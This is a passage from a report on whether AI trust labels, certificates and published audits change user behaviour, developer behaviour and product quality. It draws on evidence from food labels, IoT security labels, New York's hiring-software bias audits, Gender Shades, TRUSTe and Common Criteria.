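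The experiment is a reason to doubt that higher trust ratings change what people do, although a warning on a chatbot that keeps agreeing with you may work differently from a certificate you see before buying. Participants in the certification experiments had never used the systems they rated, so they had little besides the label to go on. Once people have talked to a chatbot or seen how their investment performed, they seem to give that experience more weight than the label.

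### More trust or better-placed trust

A label could be popular, increase sales and still do harm if it made people rely on a system more than its reliability warrants. Psychologists call trust "calibrated" when it matches how reliable the system is. De Almeida and colleagues and Pfeuffer both present labels as a way to achieve this, but their experiments can't test whether labels do, because the systems in them had no actual level of reliability for trust to match.

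People may read too much into labels. The audit behind the Digital Trust Label covers security, data protection, reliability of service and fair treatment of users. When Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the label, interviewees noticed that it gave no measure of the AI's accuracy, and some worried about "blind trust". Only two found that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. Yet the label raised trust even in high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, where patients presumably care most about accuracy. In the survey, 71 percent said they would be more likely to accept a decision from an AI system with the label, though only 55 percent thought it addressed their concerns.

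Tausch and colleagues cite research from 1999 on WebTrust, a seal through which accountants vouched for a website's business practices and security. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, even though the accountants had not examined the products.

A numerical example shows why it isn't enough to measure trust in the labelled product. Suppose recruiters judging candidates on their own are right 75 percent of the time. They have two AI tools, used equally often. One gives correct advice in 90 percent of cases and the other in 60 percent, but the recruiters can't tell which is which. They follow either tool's advice 70 percent of the time, whether or not it is correct, and otherwise decide for themselves. Overall they will be right 75 percent of the time, the same as without the tools.

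Now suppose a certifier labels the better tool. If recruiters follow it 85 percent of the time and become warier of the other, following that one only 50 percent of the time, they will be right in 78 percent of cases. But if the label reassures them about AI in general and they follow both tools 85 percent of the time, they will still be right in only 75 percent of cases. A survey about the labelled tool would find the same large increase in trust in both scenarios. A wrong label does more damage the more people respond to it. If the certifier had labelled the worse tool by mistake and the recruiters had responded as in the first scenario, they would be right in only 72 percent of cases.

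An experiment to distinguish these scenarios would need at least two working systems whose error rates the researchers already know. The researchers would put the label on the better system for some participants, on the worse one for others, and on neither for the rest. Participants would use both systems for a task with correct answers and earn money for getting them right. The researchers would compare how often people in each group follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. Ideally, the task would run long enough to show whether the label still matters once people have seen the systems make mistakes.

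Such an experiment looks feasible, since Ibrahim and colleagues ran live conversations with more than two thousand people. Researchers could use the ranking tool from the earlier example and deliberately bias it against women. They would ask recruiters to shortlist candidates with it, show a certificate to half the recruiters, and count how many well-qualified women each group shortlisted despite a low ranking.

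## Do labels and published audits change what developers do?

A label can help people who never look at it if it leads the maker to improve the product. Food companies have changed recipes in response to labels, and three makers of face-analysis software cut their errors sharply after researchers published test results that named them. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software has had much less visible effect, partly because employers can decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover them.

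Losing even a few customers may be enough to make a company change its product. Suppose a cereal company sells 2 million boxes a year at a profit of $1 each, and a new warning about sugar drives away 3 percent of its buyers. The company loses $60,000 a year. If a less sugary recipe costs $50,000 to develop and tastes about the same, winning those buyers back would pay for it within a year. The 97 percent who ignored the warning would then eat less sugar too. Similarly, a label on hiring software could help job applicants, even though employers choose the software.

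### Recipes and diets

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies of labels on packages, menus and shelves, and analysed changes in what people ate separately from changes in what companies sold. Labels reduced the calories people consumed by 6.6 percent and the fat by 10.6 percent. In companies' products, sodium fell by 8.9 percent and artificial trans fat by 64.3 percent.

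The figures for producers rest on very few studies, four for sodium and three for trans fat. The confidence interval for sodium runs from a fall of 17.3 percent to a fall of 0.6 percent, so the true effect could be close to zero. The fall in trans fat is too large to dismiss as near zero, but labels may not have caused all of it, since some governments also acted against trans fat directly, as Denmark did when it restricted it by law in 2004.

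Companies did not detectably change the calories, saturated fat or fibre in their products, although few studies looked at these. Sodium and artificial trans fat are additives, and Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior author, suggested in Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018) that companies can alter additives more easily than what a food naturally contains. AI developers may also start with the easiest changes, such as writing a missing document rather than retraining a model.

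Since 2016, Chile has required warnings on packaged foods that exceed set limits for calories, sugar, saturated fat or sodium. The share of products over at least one limit fell from 51 to 44 percent, according to earlier research cited in *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods* (2025), a study of similar labels in Mexico. Chile then tightened the limits in stages, and *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* (2025) found that the share of products over the final limits fell substantially across those stages, mostly for sugar and sodium.

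Many companies did just enough to avoid the warning. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that products bunched at the limits. A drink slightly over the limit can lose its warning with a small change to the recipe, whereas one far above it would need a large change. Even so, people's diets improved. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Chileans cut their sugar intake by 9 percent and calories by 6 percent. How much companies reformulated varied a lot between types of food, probably because some recipes cost more to change than others.

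Chile's warnings are compulsory, while most AI labels are voluntary. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan, 2023) reviewed 39 studies of how food makers respond to labels and found that recipes changed more, and more consistently, under compulsory schemes. Voluntary labels that rated or endorsed a food appeared on fewer than 35 percent of products, and companies tended to put them on their healthier ones. Shangguan and colleagues found no difference between voluntary and compulsory labels, but they had so few studies of producers that they could easily have missed one.

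The label's design also mattered. In the studies that Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan reviewed, labels that gave numbers without explaining them did not lead companies to reformulate their foods, but nearly all the studies of labels that included some judgment of the food found at least some change.

### Security labels for connected devices

Internet-connected cameras, routers and light bulbs are a closer comparison to AI than breakfast cereal is, because buyers can't see how secure they are and makers can change them after the sale. Singapore launched its four-level Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for these devices in October 2020. Level 1 requires basics such as unique default passwords and software updates. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Consumers*, a Level 2 product must meet all the mandatory requirements of international standards. Level 3 means the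 product has "no known vulnerabilities", and Level 4 means it resists common attacks. The scheme combines self-attestation by makers with independent testing.

The Straits Times' *3 Singapore smart home hub, Wi-Fi router brands carry new cyber-security label* (2020) found that the first four products with a Level 1 label cost about the same as unlabelled rivals, which suggests that their makers were not earning a premium for security. Makers also showed little interest in some of the higher levels at first. When the Atlantic Council (2022), a US think tank, reviewed the scheme, no product held Level 3, and the Council suggested that Singapore might simplify the levels.

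Uptake has since grown. By October 2025, makers had applied for labels on more than 950 products and received more than 800, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*. But these counts don't show whether makers improved their devices' security to get a label. A maker whose camera already had unique passwords could apply without changing it, much as food companies put voluntary labels on their healthier products. Before-and-after tests would show how often makers get labels for devices they haven't changed.

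Singapore requires all home routers on sale there to meet Level 1 of its cybersecurity labelling scheme, so for these devices the label works as a licence. The government plans to raise the minimum to Level 2 by the end of 2027. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026) explains that Level 1 does not protect against attacks on weak encryption, authentication or storage. It also cites a 2025 global operation that found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers. The figure doesn't show whether Level 1 helped, because it doesn't separate labelled devices from others. But makers that want to keep selling routers there will have to meet the new standard whether or not shoppers care about it.

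Singapore is a small market, so a maker might not redesign a product for it alone. Agreements with other countries give makers more reason to do so. The agency's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* explains that a single application for Level 3 or 4 can earn both the Singaporean and the Finnish label. Singapore treats Germany's security label as equivalent to Level 2, and the basic level of South Korea's certificate as equivalent to Level 3. The Level 1 application is simpler for products that comply with British law on device security.

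The United States has made much less progress. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, set up the framework for a voluntary label called the Cyber Trust Mark. It conditionally approved 11 organisations to award the mark and chose one of them, the testing company UL Solutions, to lead the programme. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reported that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because UL had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China. UL stepped down that December. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, disputed the case for the investigation in Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026), arguing that the FCC could simply have required UL to test outside China.

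The FCC appointed a replacement, the non-profit ioXt Alliance, in April 2026. FCC staff were then still reviewing UL's first recommendations and had not yet released them for public comment, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). So two years after the framework, makers still had no final rules to design for. Food companies in Belgium cut salt and sugar in breakfast cereals before a new label arrived, according to one of the studies in Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan's review. But a maker can only do this if it knows roughly what the label will require.

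### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates it uses the software. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

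The audit compares a tool's results across sexes, races and combinations of the two. If the tool selects candidates to advance, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool gives above-median scores to 310 of the men and 190 of the women. The men's rate is 51.7 percent (310/600) and the women's is 47.5 percent (190/400), so the women's impact ratio is 0.92 (47.5/51.7). US regulators use the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this result looks fine. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking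 this law, although it may be breaking others.

The audit can also miss serious bias. If the employer interviews only the 50 applicants with the highest scores, and 42 of them are men, then 7 percent of the men and 2 percent of the women get an interview. The ratio for interviews, which are what matter to applicants, is 0.29, but the published figure is still 0.92. The audit also does not take qualifications into account. If the women who applied were better qualified on average, a tool that marked them down could still produce a ratio of 1.

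Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide bias at each of them. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For one job the tool advances 60 men and 30 women, and for the other 30 men and 60 women. In each case the disadvantaged sex advances at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5. In the combined data, 90 of 200 applicants of each sex advance, so the ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to merge data this way, and recommends distinguishing the ratios for individual positions from the overall ones.

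These weaknesses affect real audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits that employers and software vendors had published by early November 2024. Of these, 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 women, and the sex of another 25 applicants was not recorded. If all 25 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 32 percent (40/125) to 52 percent (65/125), depending on how many of the 25 the tool selected. If the men's rate were 50 percent, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04.

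Gerchick and colleagues found that, in the audits that gave enough information for this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. If applicants with missing data resembled the rest, the share falls to 28 percent. The law allows test data where real data are too scarce, and a few audits used randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats real applicants.

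### Who posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer over about two weeks in autumn 2023. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 14 of the 267 employers hiring in New York City had posted an audit.

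The search can't show that about 95 percent of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, or may not have known about the law. Some may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have kept an audit private. Others may have emailed their notices, or posted the documents where the students didn't look.

Most importantly, employers may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its own staff. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an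 outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it.

The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum fine is about $550,000 a year, whereas a discrimination lawsuit that uses the audit as evidence could cost far more. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

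The results look worse in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, where 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The gap between the two figures is partly due to how they are counted, since each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent. Both collections leave out audits that employers did not publish, so we can't use either to measure how biased hiring tools in the city are.

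Enforcement did little to change employers' calculations. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, and in December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, called its enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. The department found one problem in the audits that 32 companies had posted, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

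None of this shows whether the tools improved. Gerchick and colleagues found both a 2023 and a 2024 audit for 13 of the 25 reports from the first year. Some of the later audits seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a tool had changed. The clearest response came from a company that told Wright and colleagues it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but kept using them elsewhere. That complied with the law but gave the vendor little reason to improve the tool.

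The law also binds the wrong party if the aim is to improve the software. It applies only to employers, but most of them lease their tools from vendors, who hold the training data and can change the model. An employer could still refuse to renew a contract after a bad audit, and perhaps some have. Illinois has taken a more direct approach than requiring audits to be published. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

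### A public test that named companies

The best evidence that publicity can change an AI product comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017 a study called Gender Shades tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament. All three made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but IBM's and Megvii's misclassified about a third of the darker-skinned women. The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018, naming the companies.

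Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error had fallen too. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered. The table shows the gap between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

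| Company | Named in the first test | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The cells for Amazon and Kairos in 2017 are empty because nobody knows how they performed that year, so we can't use these two companies to estimate how much the named companies would have improved anyway. Amazon might have improved as fast as Microsoft from a worse start. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if all three named companies had fixed the same obscure problem for unrelated reasons within about seven months of hearing about it. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the study when they announced their new versions. It seems very likely that the test caused much of the improvement.

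It is less clear how far the improvement went beyond the test. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, which made it harder to tune a product to them, but the published study explained how to build a similar set. Such software also does more than guess gender. A 2019 US government study of 189 algorithms found that, when checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many were 10 to 100 times more likely to make a false match for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. One attempted fix also caused a new problem, because IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to this use.

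IBM's own figures show why it mattered that outsiders ran the second test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only cases where its software was more than 99 percent confident, which presumably left out many of the hardest faces.

This test differed from New York's audits in several ways. Every company's software was tested on the same photographs, so buyers could compare the results, and no company could withhold a bad one. The companies named were also the ones that could fix the software. The result was easy to understand too. A journalist needs no training to explain that a product misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women, but few would write a story about an impact ratio of 0.76.

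Naming companies does not always lead them to improve, though. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also scores developers by name, yet the average score fell in 2025. Part of the reason may be that publishing more about a model can help a developer's competitors and attract few customers, whereas better training data can fix a face classifier in a few months and improve the product for everyone.

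### The missing study of AI certificates

There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares developers who obtained an AI certificate with similar developers who did not, and measures whether their products changed. Announcements by certified companies can't substitute for such a study, because they come only from companies that applied and passed.

A better study will be possible when the EU AI Act's requirements for recruitment tools take effect in December 2027. Researchers could start now by sending invented applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, to tools sold in the EU and to tools sold only elsewhere. They could then repeat the test in 2028 to see whether the EU tools had improved more.

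This comparison could understate the law's effect, because a vendor that sells in both markets may improve a single worldwide version, which its rivals elsewhere might then copy. Researchers could also compare tools launched shortly before the deadline with those launched shortly after. But the exemption for tools already on sale gives a vendor with a weak product a reason to launch it early, which would make the later tools look better even if the law had improved none of them.

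## Are certified products better than uncertified ones?

There is no study of AI certificates, so the best evidence comes from comparisons of certified and uncertified websites and workplaces. Websites with a well-known privacy seal were about twice as likely as others to do things like send spam or offer unwanted software, but workplaces with a safety certificate had fewer injuries than similar workplaces without one.

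A difference like this can arise because better or worse companies applied, which researchers call selection. It can also arise because companies improved in order to pass, which is the effect of the certificate. The reason may not matter to a buyer, so long as the certified product is better, but it should matter to a government deciding whether to promote a certificate, because selection sorts companies without improving them.

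### How a certificate can mark a worse group

Suppose a market has 1,000 firms, of which 100 are unsafe. A certifier rejects 60 percent of the unsafe firms that apply and, by mistake, 5 percent of the safe ones. If every firm applies, 40 unsafe firms and 855 safe ones pass. About 4.5 percent of certified firms (40/895) are then unsafe, compared with 10 percent of all firms, so buyers have good reason to look for the certificate.

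Now suppose that only 20 percent of safe firms apply, perhaps because their customers already trust them, compared with 80 percent of unsafe firms. The check is as good as before, but it now passes 171 safe firms and 32 unsafe ones, so 15.8 percent of certified firms (32/203) are unsafe. Only 8.5 percent of the 797 firms without a certificate are unsafe, so a buyer who insists on a certificate is nearly twice as likely to end up with an unsafe firm as one who chooses an uncertified firm.

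| | All firms apply | Unsafe firms are keener |
|---|---|---|
| Safe applicants | 900 | 180 |
| Unsafe applicants | 100 | 80 |
| Safe firms certified | 855 | 171 |
| Unsafe firms certified | 40 | 32 |
| Unsafe share of certified firms | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| Unsafe share of all other firms | 57.1% | 8.5% |

This is adverse selection, and it can happen even when the check has some effect. In the second case, 31 percent of applicants were unsafe and the check halved that share, but this wasn't enough to make up for how many unsafe firms had applied.

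A certificate is a good sign only if a safe firm is more likely to get one than an unsafe firm. In the second case, a safe firm's chance is 19 percent (0.20 × 0.95) and an unsafe firm's is 32 percent (0.80 × 0.40). With these applicants, the check would have to reject more than 76 percent of the unsafe ones for the certificate to be a good sign.

This problem doesn't arise with Spence's job applicants, because good and bad workers gain the same amount from the signal and bad workers find it harder to obtain. An unsafe firm may gain more from passing a check than a safe one does, since it has more doubts to overcome. Unsafe firms can therefore still want a check that is harder for them to pass.

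### Privacy seals on websites

TRUSTe ran the best-known seal for websites' privacy practices in the 2000s. Companies paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal and qualified largely by describing their own practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used data from the company SiteAdvisor to check whether sites with the seal deserved it. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites, entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also used virtual computers to install programs that the sites offered and scan for spyware.

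Edelman looked at about half a million of the most popular websites. Of the 924 that had TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5 percent of those without it. One of the 50, Maxmoolah, promised free gifts to people who completed a series of offers. An email address submitted to it as a test received 485 messages a week.

Sites that collect email addresses have more reason to want a privacy seal than recipe pages do, and they also have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. That could alone explain the link between the seal and bad behaviour, so Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and took account of each site's popularity and type. The link was weaker among these sites but still statistically significant.

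The sealed group also seems to have got worse over time. None of the 28 sites that had the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of the 1,554 that had it in January 2006 were. (This is lower than the 5.4 percent figure, presumably because it includes less popular sites.) Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal its good name, and that worse sites then applied to share it. The evidence is indirect, because he had no old test results and judged each year's sites by their recent behaviour.

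A rival seal, BBBOnline's, was harder to get. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumers' complaints, and have a satisfactory record there. Of the 287 sites with this seal, 3 were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 in an average group of that size. The numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the stricter process may have worked partly by discouraging untrustworthy sites from applying.

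BBBOnline's strictness limited how many certificates it issued. It had issued only 631, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Its general reliability seal, which involved less scrutiny, had some 50,000 members, and Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal.

### TRUSTe's defence

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by arguing that its process was rigorous. It said that, on average, 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. The refusal rate is weak evidence of rigour because it doesn't show whether TRUSTe turned away the right applicants.

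The required changes are a better argument, because the seal would have caused them. Sealed sites might have started out worse than average, improved, and still been worse than average. Edelman's comparison can't rule this out, though the improvement would be little help to a visitor who took the seal as a recommendation.

TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's rules for websites also put no limit on how many emails a site could send and did not restrict the software it offered, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors worry about, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. Visitors probably didn't know that the rules left these things out, just as people seemed to read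 too much into the Swiss label for AI.

Edelman's examples also include Gratis Internet, a holder of TRUSTe's privacy seal that sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy. TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis in 2004 and cleared it. It later publicly terminated Gratis's certification, and cited this as proof that it enforced its rules, noting that it had acted before New York's attorney general sued.

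TRUSTe also responded about the four other sites that Edelman had singled out. It said that two had left the programme, one had been on its public list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two sites that left had held their certificates for at least 8 and 13 months, and that their practices had been bad all along.

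According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015), which protects consumers, TRUSTe also promised to recertify companies every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe said the missed reviews made up less than 10 percent of its recertifications in that period, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. These lapses don't explain Edelman's results, because his main data come from January 2006.

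TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. Consumer groups called the sum far too low to deter anyone. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, the FTC replied that the amount reflected a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it skipped. Because the penalty took back only part of that income, a certifier that expected to be caught some of the time would still have profited from skipping reviews.

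### Security flaws in certified products

Common Criteria, the security standard described earlier, involves far more scrutiny than a website seal. Certification can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also produces public records, and *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) used them to find out how many certified products had known security flaws.

The researchers' software downloaded the documents for 5,356 current and expired certificates and looked for the same products in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of publicly known flaws. It counted a match if the vendor was the same, the version numbers agreed and the product names were nearly identical. Two researchers then checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89 percent of them correct.

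The software found flaws for 362 certificates, or about 7 percent. That is a minimum, because only 684 certificates matched any product in the database. Smartcard makers, for example, rarely report flaws there, so Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis, even though some of the most serious known flaws involve them. The chips in Estonia's identity cards contained a certified component that generated weak encryption keys, a flaw known as ROCA.

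Of the flaws matched to other products, 59 percent became public after the product was certified. This figure doesn't measure the share of flaws that the testing laboratories missed, because some may have entered the product with a later update. The percentage also depends on when products are certified. If a vendor gets a product certified in its first month on sale, almost any flaw ever found in it will count as "after certification", however good the laboratory was.

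The other 41 percent were public before certification. Vendors may have fixed many of them in the version they submitted, which the matching could not detect. But one vendor issued an update three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. That product seems to have passed with known flaws, although they may have been outside the part the laboratory examined.

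The scope of an evaluation can be very narrow. Janovsky and colleagues mention a network camera whose certification report assumed that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at the same university, says that meeting the criteria means meeting those the vendor claimed, within the defined scope. If someone buys the camera for an office with a shared network, its certification gives them no assurance about the most obvious attack, which is connecting a malicious device to that network.

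### What higher assurance levels buy

Common Criteria certificates come in levels, and higher levels require more evidence and testing. If the extra work makes products more secure, products certified at higher levels should have fewer and less serious flaws. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, where −1 would mean that a higher level always goes with fewer or less serious flaws, and 0 would mean no relationship.

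The correlation between the overall level and the number of flaws was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with the flaws' average severity was −0.28, meaning that products with higher levels tended to have milder flaws. Results were similar for nine separate requirements that make up the levels, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the product. Seven of them were associated with fewer flaws, but too weakly to make a practical difference. Six were associated with milder flaws, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.35.

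Janovsky and colleagues call the second set of relationships strong, but "moderate" seems fairer, because a correlation of −0.35 still leaves many products with both high levels and severe flaws. The pattern still makes sense, because an evaluator with a fixed budget may concentrate on faults that would let an attacker take over the product and ignore minor ones.

There are other explanations, though. A simple device that does one job is easier to certify at a high level than an operating system, and probably has less room for disastrous flaws, certified or not. Vendors that can afford high-level certification can also afford better engineers. Average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one recorded flaw, so that result leaves out most certified products.

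The number of recorded flaws is a doubtful measure of security because it depends on how hard people look. If banks and governments prefer highly certified products, researchers and attackers will study those products more closely and find more flaws, which could hide a real improvement in security. The same problem would arise with AI, where a popular chatbot will have more reported failures than an obscure one that nobody has tested.

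The analysis's main limitation is that it includes no uncertified products. It does compare the kinds of flaw in certified products with those in open-source software, and they were much the same, but whether certified products have fewer flaws is still unknown. To find out, researchers could have the same team attack certified products and closely comparable uncertified ones for the same number of hours, without telling the team which are certified.

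### Certificates for how a company is run

The closest precedents for ISO/IEC 42001 are other management-system standards. The oldest evidence concerns ISO 9001, the quality management standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) follows nearly 1,000 companies in California and compares those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not.

Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, workforce and payroll grew faster. Injuries fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

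These are good outcomes for a company, but none of them measures whether its products got better. Matching similar companies also doesn't remove all selection. Suppose a parts maker is about to win a contract with a car company that insists on ISO 9001. It gets the certificate, wins the contract and grows, while a similar firm with no such prospect does none of these. The certificate helped the parts maker by qualifying it for the contract, but perhaps without changing how it makes parts.

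Workplace safety offers a better test, because injuries are close to what the standard is meant to prevent. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used US government injury data to study OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard for health and safety. Workplaces that went on to get the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, and their injuries fell further after certification. That is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, which is also a management-system standard.

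Selection doesn't always run in this direction, even for the same standard. Other researchers have found that OHSAS 18001 certificates are concentrated in industries with more accidents. A comparison of industries and a comparison of similar workplaces can both be right, because dangerous industries have more reason to seek certification, and the more careful firms within them may be the ones that get it. A buyer who compared a certified building firm with an uncertified accountancy practice would draw the wrong conclusion about the standard.

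Companies can also write procedures to satisfy the auditor, which their staff then ignore. Researchers call this symbolic adoption, and it is a long-standing worry about ISO 14001, the environmental standard. The difference between certified and uncertified firms could therefore be small, even if the earlier studies are right that certified firms follow better practices and that these practices work.

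Suppose following the standard's practices cuts a firm's pollution by 10 percent, and 60 percent of certified firms and 40 percent of uncertified ones really follow them. On average, certified firms would pollute only about 2 percent less than uncertified ones. If auditors caught every firm that was pretending, the gap would grow to about 6 percent, without any change to the standard.

An AI company could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 symbolically by holding a risk review before every release and never changing a release because of one. A buyer can check for this by asking how many releases the company delayed or changed after a review last year, and why. If the reviews have never led to a change, the releases may not have needed any, or the reviews may be only a formality.

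### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, has the most impressive figures of any certificate discussed here. It requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, access controls, malware protection and prompt updates. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires an assessor to test the organisation's systems.

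Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the government, reports that certified organisations made 80 percent fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same cyber insurance policy. Anne W, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre, later wrote in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to claim, based on data from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. Clark cited the 92 percent figure in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech she gave as cyber security minister, and said that the government could "now prove" that the scheme works.

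We can't tell from this figure. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1 percent, held a certificate in February 2024. Such a small, self-selected group is likely to be unusual.

Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose organisations with all five protections have a 1 percent chance of making a claim each year, and the others have a 6 percent chance. Suppose also that every certified organisation has the protections, as do 20 percent of uncertified ones, roughly the share of British businesses that reported having all five in a 2023 survey. Then 1 percent of certified organisations and 5 percent of uncertified ones (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6) would claim each year. Certified organisations would claim 80 percent less often even if they had all put the protections in place before hearing of the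 scheme.

That may be close to the truth. Pye Tait Consulting asked current and former certificate holders how likely they would have been to adopt each protection without Cyber Essentials, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. People tend to overestimate what they would have done unprompted, and one large company told the evaluators that it knew about 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life only because of the scheme. But if the answers are even roughly right, much of the 80 percent is due to selection, because the companies that got certified would probably have adopted the protections anyway.

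The insurance may distort the comparison further. The policy is free for certified organisations with a turnover under £20 million, but it covers only £25,000. Some of these organisations said they already had larger policies, so they may have claimed on those instead. Uncertified organisations with the same policy presumably paid for it, and those that pay for cyber insurance may be the ones that expect to need it.

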